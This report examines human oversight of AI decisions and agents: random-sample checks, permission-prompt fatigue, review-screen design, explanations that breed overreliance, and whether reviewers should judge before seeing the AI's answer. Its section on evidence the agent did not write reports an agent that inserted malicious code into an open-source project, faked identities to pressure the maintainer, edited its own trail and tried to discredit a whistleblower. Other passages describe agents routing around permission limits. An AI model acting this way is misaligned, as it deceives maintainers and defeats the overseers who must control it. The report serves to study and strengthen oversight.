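The 50 random checks are the office's only regular check on the 675 recommendations it ranks as safe. In the example, 15 of those are wrong. A week's sample will contain about one of them on average, and in nearly a third of weeks it will contain none, so a week without errors is little evidence that the recommendations are all correct.

Over 13 weeks the sample grows to 650 cases with about 14 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate among the "safe" cases at roughly 1% to 3.5%. That assumes the reviewers find every error in the sample. If they catch only 80%, the estimate will be too low, so it may be worth giving these cases a longer check or a second reviewer. Reviewers may also skim the random cases if they know which ones they are, which is a reason to mix them into the ordinary queue.

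The random sample can pick up a new fault much faster. Suppose the rules on carers' earnings changed and the AI began wrongly refusing 20 more claims a week, all with high confidence. Routing by confidence would send none of them to a reviewer, while the random sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one in the first week. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error and ask why the AI had assigned it high confidence.

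### What to review when an agent acts

An AI agent that updates a company's website may take hundreds of actions before it finishes a change. A person can approve each action, approve the plan at the start, review the finished change before it goes live, or judge the outcome afterwards. Products pause for review at different points. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action in its default mode. Devin, another coding agent, stops for approval of its plan and again when it submits its code.

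A plan is short enough to read properly, and rejecting it wastes little effort because no work has started, but the agent may depart from it. A finished change shows the reviewer what the agent wrote, although it can be long. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Judging only the outcome takes the least effort, but it is safe only if the organisation can undo a bad result.

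Reviewing the finished code also misses any actions the agent took that left no trace in it, such as deleting a database or reading a file of passwords. Developers who review code carefully may still approve actions without close review. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues relied on the developers' own reports and did not observe them at work.

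### How people use permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, as with the Polish clerks. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are evidently willing to say no, though a rejected plan may be safe but not what the user wanted.

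Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it hired to work on coding tasks. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

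The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and it wanted to make the feature it was testing the default, which it did in August 2026. Even allowing for these problems, a detection rate of 13.6% is so low that having a person approve every action is probably not a strong safeguard.

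The classifier did less well in an earlier test, where it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. When a user asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, the classifier has to infer whether that includes deleting the history. The user knows the answer, so questions like this are good ones to send to a person.

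Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of Claude's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

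Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when needed. But it acknowledges that the product's default settings push new users towards step-by-step approval, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, which fits the idea that people add most when they know something the AI does not.

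Interrupting an agent doesn't help when its action takes a second and can't be undone. Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified about 8,000 (0.8%) as irreversible, though its classifications could be wrong in either direction. If they are roughly right, an organisation could require prior approval for irreversible actions and have people monitor the rest.

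On this basis, Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Developers also seem to want agents to stop less often and at better-chosen points. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Automated checks can considerably reduce interruptions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar feature, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all. After a block, the agent often finds a safer way to continue by itself. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

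Sending the right actions to a person does not guarantee a good decision. Yan also asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In one group, a model decided which actions needed human approval. It escalated all seven, but participants approved them 46% of the time. Participants who had to review all 18 actions approved the seven 40% of the time. Some participants may have liked the extra help, since more than 80% in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But around 40% in each group also let it read private messages, which the task did not require.

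### Amazon's case against repeated approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that human approval is a weak control for AI agents. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compared them to emergency room nurses, who run to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after weeks of false ones.

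Amazon's alternative to human-in-the-loop oversight is "accountability end to end", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026). Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions. Each agent also has a maximum set of permissions, which a further policy narrows for each task.

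The Anthropic experiment supports Brandwine's claim that people get worse with repetition, but not the claim that they start well. The testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some prompts are hard to judge even when the reviewer isn't tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31. For example, a user asked to approve running a routine-looking setup script can't tell from the request what the script contains.

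Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, replies that Amazon sells the infrastructure for running agents, and that its customers can run far more agents if a person isn't involved at each step. Hembree accepts that this interest doesn't make Brandwine wrong. But it means that the claim, like Anthropic's figures, needs evidence from people with nothing to sell. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests lead to unsafe clicking, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for independent confirmation. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

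Amazon still uses some human review. After a series of outages, it added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. These reviews are consistent with Brandwine's argument, which is about rapid, repeated approval of single actions, not about a senior engineer reading one finished change or a benefits reviewer spending 20 minutes on a claim.

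A more serious objection is that accountability comes after the damage and can't undo it, for example by restoring a deleted database. It may also put the person who deployed the agent in the "moral crumple zone" if they could not have prevented the action. Amazon's arrangement therefore depends heavily on the limits that people set in advance, and agents can work around those. Brandwine said that an agent trying to delete a database will look for another way if it lacks permission, and that explaining the reason for a refusal works much better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Someone who refuses an agent access to a password file could then also forbid any other way of getting the passwords.

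People also find it hard to commit to limits in advance. Before the simulated day began, a third group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 67% of them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on every action individually. The cause of this difference is uncertain, because the groups differed in several ways and Yan added extra participants to the third group after the random assignment.

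## Giving reviewers the material they need to disagree

A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends partly on what the review screen contains. Suppose a benefits office helps with rent for people whose income is no more than £1,500 a month. A claimant earned £1,140 last month and moved £600 from her savings account to her current account. The AI counted both sums as income, for a total of £1,740, and recommended refusing her claim. The recommendation is wrong because transfers between a person's own accounts don't count as income.

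### One refusal on two screens

A poor review screen shows the recommendation, a confidence score of 96% and a paragraph of reasons. According to the paragraph, the claimant's income of £1,740 exceeds the £1,500 limit, and the bank statement and application form support the income figure. The reviewer can confirm that 1,740 is more than 1,500 and may think this counts as checking. But the AI made its mistake in calculating the £1,740, and to find it the reviewer would have to open the claimant's file in another system and redo the sum.

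A better screen shows the same recommendation with the following material.

| Item | What the screen shows | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Links from each claim to its source | £1,740 = £1,140 + £600, with each sum linked to its line in the bank statement. The second line reads "from savings 4471" | See that the £600 is not income |
| Original evidence | The full bank statement and application form | Confirm that account 4471 belongs to the claimant, and look for other income |
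| What the AI did not see | "Could not read: photo of savings statement" | Open the photo and check that £600 left the account |
| Error rate on similar cases | "Of 120 income refusals that staff rechecked, 14 were wrong" | Judge how much suspicion the refusal deserves |
| Uncertainty | "Type of payment unclear: £600" | Start with the weakest point |
| Strongest case for another answer | "Without the £600, income is £360 below the limit" | See that the decision turns on one payment |
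| Consequences | "Refuse: no rent support, one month to appeal. Award: £310 a month, recoverable if wrong" | Decide how long to spend on the claim |

The link to the bank statement lets a reviewer see the error in seconds. The full statement also shows it, but only a reviewer who thought to look for the £600 would find it. The other items mostly help the reviewer decide where to look, or how carefully. If the bank had printed only "credit £600", the link would have given the reviewer a reason for doubt, but only the unread photo could have settled the question.

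An office needn't show all seven items for every claim, since reading them takes time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on overseeing AI agents, recommends choosing cues to suit the task and the person doing it. For an income refusal, the links and the list of unread documents probably belong at the top.

### Convincing reasons and checkable ones

A written rationale like the one on the poor screen can make people agree with an AI more often without improving their decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries in a health innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

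On criteria that required personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible to this as non-experts. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference.

A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), compares the 3,002 screening decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts. Screeners who received AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI help, but adding rationales didn't improve decisions further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, because screeners given rationales followed too many mistaken recommendations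 to reject. A recommendation to reject counted as mistaken if an expert panel would have let the entry through, though experts can also misjudge early-stage ideas.

Some screeners still thought for themselves when given a rationale. Those who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds also overrode it more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. Reading closely may have helped them find mistakes, or people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more.

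Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same with 320 online participants, who used a short table of facts to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. When a written explanation was added, participants followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and their accuracy stayed about the same. An exploratory analysis suggested that the most persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

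Expertise offers some protection against misleading explanations. In a *Nature Medicine* experiment on skin lesions, described in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI answers reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% on their own and by 21.1% when accompanied by a written explanation. Primary care physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Explanations also helped the physicians recognise when they were right, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the answer alone did.

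Visual explanations can also fail. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

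The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not prevent this, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the model is unreliable, and then work out what is wrong with the patient.

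### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. On this view, it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model worked. The link to the line marked "from savings" lets a reviewer verify the answer, but the heat maps do not.

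Their argument is based on an idea from computer science, where some problems take a long time to solve but have answers that are quick to check. Finding a way to colour a complicated map with three colours, so that no neighbouring regions match, may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished map border by border. Similarly, an AI can do the slow work of searching a claimant's file, and a person can quickly check what it found.

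Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations brought no such gain beyond what a recommendation with a confidence score could achieve. The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only five successes and Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the experiments.

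A check can also work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Likewise, the savings transfer invalidates the AI's reason for refusing the rent claim but doesn't prove that the claimant is entitled to support.

Fok and Weld think most decisions can't be verified easily whatever the explanation, which limits what any review screen can achieve. A reviewer can check last month's income against a bank statement, but no document in the file can settle whether an illness will keep a claimant out of work for the next year. A fluent rationale is most likely to persuade reviewers on questions like the second, and calling the claimant may help more there than improving the screen.

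Checking also has to be easy enough for people to bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the wrong exit for one maze in five. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze.

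In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, presumably because they took so much effort to follow. In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

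The mazes were a favourable case because every wrong path crossed a wall, so a careful person could always find the mistake. But a rationale for refusing a benefit can be consistent and still start from a false premise, so the reviewer needs the bank statement as well as the reasoning.

A newer experiment gives stronger evidence for showing reviewers the AI's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, some with help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a short answer.

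Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors, but the evidence is weak. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, similar to the 25% to 31% among those who saw the short answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The reasoning group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. That restriction removes many of the informative cases.

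### Source passages, links and missing documents

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers about documents using the full text, a few passages retrieved by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. Participants worked faster with the passages than with the full text, and the quality of their work was comparable. They were also quick with the explanation, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

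If the benefits office could cut a real check from 20 minutes to 12 by showing reviewers the right passages, they could check 625 claims a week instead of 375. Catching fewer errors per claim could cancel out the gain, so the office would need to measure both the time per check and the errors caught per claim.

People seem more likely to open evidence when it is placed alongside the AI's output than when it is on another website. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues gave people two evidence passages alongside an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. In an earlier experiment with links to outside websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28%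 of the time. The tasks differed, though, and people whose job is to check facts have more reason to open the evidence than people who just want an answer.

In that earlier experiment, answers with sources led to less overreliance even though most people never opened them. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the sources may explain this. The researchers had vetted every source, but there is no such guarantee with an ordinary AI system. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that chatbots sometimes misrepresent or invent the sources they cite. It also describes research in which checking the sources improved people's judgement but did not eliminate overreliance. A review screen should therefore display the original passage, copied from the stored document by ordinary software, rather than the AI's paraphrase.

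An explanation can also point people to evidence they already have. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI answering questions together and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%.

Even when the passages are good, the reviewer sees only the ones the AI found. The British mammogram readers, for example, did worse when the AI missed a cancer and so left no mark to inspect. A benefits reviewer who follows every link can confirm that each cited document says what the AI reported, but may never learn about a letter the AI could not read. The screen should list documents the AI failed to open, questions the claimant left blank and records the system cannot access, such as a caseworker's notes from a home visit.

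Reviewers may also avoid evidence that makes a decision uncomfortable. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants played a lender who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Reviewers in an office that sets targets for refusals might similarly avoid evidence in the claimant's favour. Putting that evidence on the main screen instead of behind a link makes it harder to avoid.

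### Error rates and uncertainty

On the example screens, the 96% is the AI's confidence in its own answer, and the 14 wrong refusals out of 120 are errors that staff found by checking. This suggests an error rate of about 12% for income refusals, with a plausible range of 7% to 19%. Across all claims, the office's AI is wrong 5% of the time, so a reviewer who knew only that figure would trust this refusal too much.

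People seem to pay more attention to an AI's track record than to its confidence score. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin found that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy people observed had more effect on whether they accepted its answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found that the AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer.

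People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if they find out how each case ended. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only an AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right, and got immediate feedback. They learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, and even for scores that were reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error. Benefits reviewers rarely get such feedback, and when they do, it may arrive months later through an appeal. The office therefore has to correct the scores for them by checking past cases and displaying the result.

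Some uncertainty displays do help. In earlier work that Marusich and colleagues cite, people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. The traffic-light ratings in the trial of AI-trained physicians also helped, though perhaps by serving as a second opinion.

A note such as "Type of payment unclear: £600" is more useful than a general score such as "82% confident" because it shows the reviewer what to look up. But the note appears only if the AI flags the payment as uncertain. If the AI has classed the transfer as earnings with high confidence, that row of the screen will be blank, and the blank row could reassure the reviewer even though the error rate should be a concern.

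### The case for another answer

Radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues were more likely to accept GPT-4's mistakes when they saw a ranked list of alternatives, even though doctors often list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Those who saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, at least twice as often as those who saw only one answer. GPT-4's first choice was wrong on more cases in the list format, so the groups did not always face the same mistakes, but the gap is large.

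Showing reviewers the AI's two leading answers doesn't seem to be enough either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the two answers helped people on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but on the 76 it had got wrong, they did no better than without help.

Showing reviewers evidence for and against an answer is more promising. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw reasons why the claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false. This fits the verifiability argument. A reviewer who sees only "Alternatively, award" has another option but no reason to choose it. Adding "without the £600, income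 is £360 below the limit" gives them a reason and shows which fact to check.

An AI critic is a model used to find faults in another model's output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics to review computer code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

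False objections could be a serious problem in a benefits office, where most recommendations are right. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 recommendations and objects to 80% of the 50 wrong ones and 10% of the 950 right ones. It would make 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. If reviewers acted on every justified objection and half of the unjustified ones, they would fix 40 errors and introduce about 48, leaving more errors than if there had been no review. So each objection has to come with something the reviewer can check, just as each recommendation does.

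The critic also needs some independence from the first AI. It should read the original documents, because if it works from the first AI's summary, in which the £600 already appears as earnings, it can only dispute the conclusion. It should preferably be a different model, since one model can repeat a mistake under many different prompts.

### Wording the consequences

Telling reviewers what each choice will do helps them decide how much care a case needs, but the wording can steer their decision. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes two experiments in which 529 people chose between products, with a language model's explanation that included a verified fact about a product's sustainability. When the explanation stated the fact plainly, people chose the sustainable product no more often than chance. When it presented the same fact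 as a positive consequence, or as something other people valued, the odds of choosing that product roughly doubled.

Caseworkers differ from shoppers, but the wording of a choice probably affects them too. "Refusing saves £310 a month" and "refusing leaves the claimant £310 short" describe the same event. A neutral screen would state, for both choices, who gains or loses money, how much, how soon, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. Staff should write these statements in advance so that the AI doesn't compose a new argument for its own recommendation each time.

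### Evidence that the agent did not write

In the rent claim, the decisive evidence came from a bank, but a person reviewing an AI agent's work may have only the agent's own account of it. The agent writes the code, the summary of what the code does, the tests and often the report that the tests passed. If it has misunderstood the task, all of them can contain the same misunderstanding. An agent trying to get a change accepted may also leave out evidence against it.

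The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's control. Version-control software can show which lines changed, whatever is in the summary. A separate machine can run tests that the agent has no permission to edit, and the operating system can log the files that the agent opened and the addresses it contacted. If an endorsement accompanies the change, the reviewer needs to know that the endorser exists.

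An incident in July 2026 shows why endorsements need checking. In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the change.

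The warning came from a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student warned the maintainer, and that the agent used another false account to try to discredit the student. If the maintainer had relied only on the discussion page, much of the support they saw for the change would have come from the agent.

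AISI had switched off some of the usual safety filters for the test. One refusal also doesn't show how often maintainers catch such changes. AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people's vigilance.

Questioning the agent is a poor substitute for outside evidence. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model produced more forceful arguments for it. A reviewer who finds a suspicious change will learn more from running the code in isolation than from asking the agent why the change is safe.

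## Whether reviewers should judge before they see the AI's answer

Both versions of the rent-claim screen show the AI's recommendation as soon as the reviewer opens the claim. The office could instead hide it until the reviewer has decided what they would do. Experiments have found different results on how much this helps, and in one recent experiment it seemed to do harm.

### Five possible orders

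If the reviewer of the rent claim sees the AI's answer first, they read the bank statement with "refuse" in mind, then confirm or override that answer.

If the reviewer judges first, the screen shows the application and the statement but no recommendation. The reviewer works out the income, records "award", and only then learns that the AI recommended refusal. They can keep their answer or change it, and the system stores both the first answer and the final one.

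The reviewer and the AI can also judge at the same time, with neither seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision takes effect. If they disagree, a second reviewer decides the claim without seeing the AI's recommendation.

When advice is available on request, the reviewer can press a button to see the AI's recommendation or decide without it. A forced delay shows the recommendation after a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, whether or not the reviewer has used that time to think.

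*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a starting point they were given. A reviewer who sees "refuse" first may stop checking once the £1,740 appears to confirm it. If they judge the case before seeing the AI's answer, they have to work out which payments count as income. They can then compare the recommendation's £1,740 with their own £1,140 and trace the £600 difference to the savings transfer.

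Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured this influence with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. A red triangle marked every finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike, so a jump in diagnoses there suggests that the triangle influenced the radiologists. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who recorded a diagnosis first reported 25% and 40%.

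Reviewers can also anchor on their own recorded answers. The radiologists who diagnosed cases before seeing the AI's answers changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with those answers. To change one, they had to reopen a finished case and accept that they had been wrong.

On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other radiologists. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Both groups were about 90% accurate overall, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. Only eight radiologists judged first, so the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

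Reviewers' judgements may shift more towards the AI's answer when they are short of time, as appeared to happen in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study.

### Evidence for thinking first

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after recording their own answer, asking for it or waiting 30 seconds.

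When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and 27% of the time under the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer works better than waiting.

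Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But the forcing designs were only slightly less popular on average. Willingness to make frequent use of the system fell from 3.78 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, which could be chance. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, that professionals in high-stakes work may accept the extra effort more readily than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems.

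Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured Need for Cognition, a trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, so the gap appeared only when they also had to choose the best replacement.

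*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Dong Yan, 2026) supports having reviewers judge first. In the study, 160 trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, half with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, those who judged before seeing it had 1.9 times the others' odds of getting both parts right. When the advice was sound, their odds were somewhat lower (0.82 times the others'), but the result was also compatible with no reduction or with a reduction of up to 40%.

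### A trial with physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with the help of a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system to get a second opinion. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the clinician's analysis with the AI's and criticising each diagnosis.

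| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). When clinicians answered first, the AI's second opinion improved these parts of their answer in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

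The second opinion was less independent than it was meant to be. The AI's instructions were to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answers, but it received both together. In a sample of cases where the clinician had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a matched clinician 3% of the time. The AI could therefore repeat a clinician's mistake and present it as a second opinion. An organisation can prevent this by having the AI save its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

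The trial also provides little evidence about catching bad advice, because the AI usually did better than the clinicians. When the AI is that strong, seeing its answer early is likely to help.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the opposite conditions. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal in four blocks of ten. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound. The others recorded their own classification first and could revise it after seeing the AI's answer.

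In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong, so a participant's score was also their detection rate. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first scored 65%, compared with 52% for those who judged first, which was the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

The participants who judged first identified heart murmurs about as accurately on their own throughout, but they became less confident in their first answers and abandoned correct ones after seeing the AI's answers. Across both groups, only six people reported without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when asked directly.

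The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, which may explain much of this. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, it will be right in 86% of their disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible. If its accuracy has dropped to 50%, it will be right in only 20% of them. The physician's best clue to the drop is that disagreements rise from 22% of recordings to 50%. But a physician who trusts the 96% figure may instead conclude that they are making more mistakes than usual.

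The result has several limits:

- Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not appear to affect the results.
- Every participant met the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have played a part.
- In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. Nobody can tell how much of the result came from the mismatched pictures and how much from the wrong recommendations.
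- An AI that goes from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases is an unusual failure, and the participants had no patient to examine.

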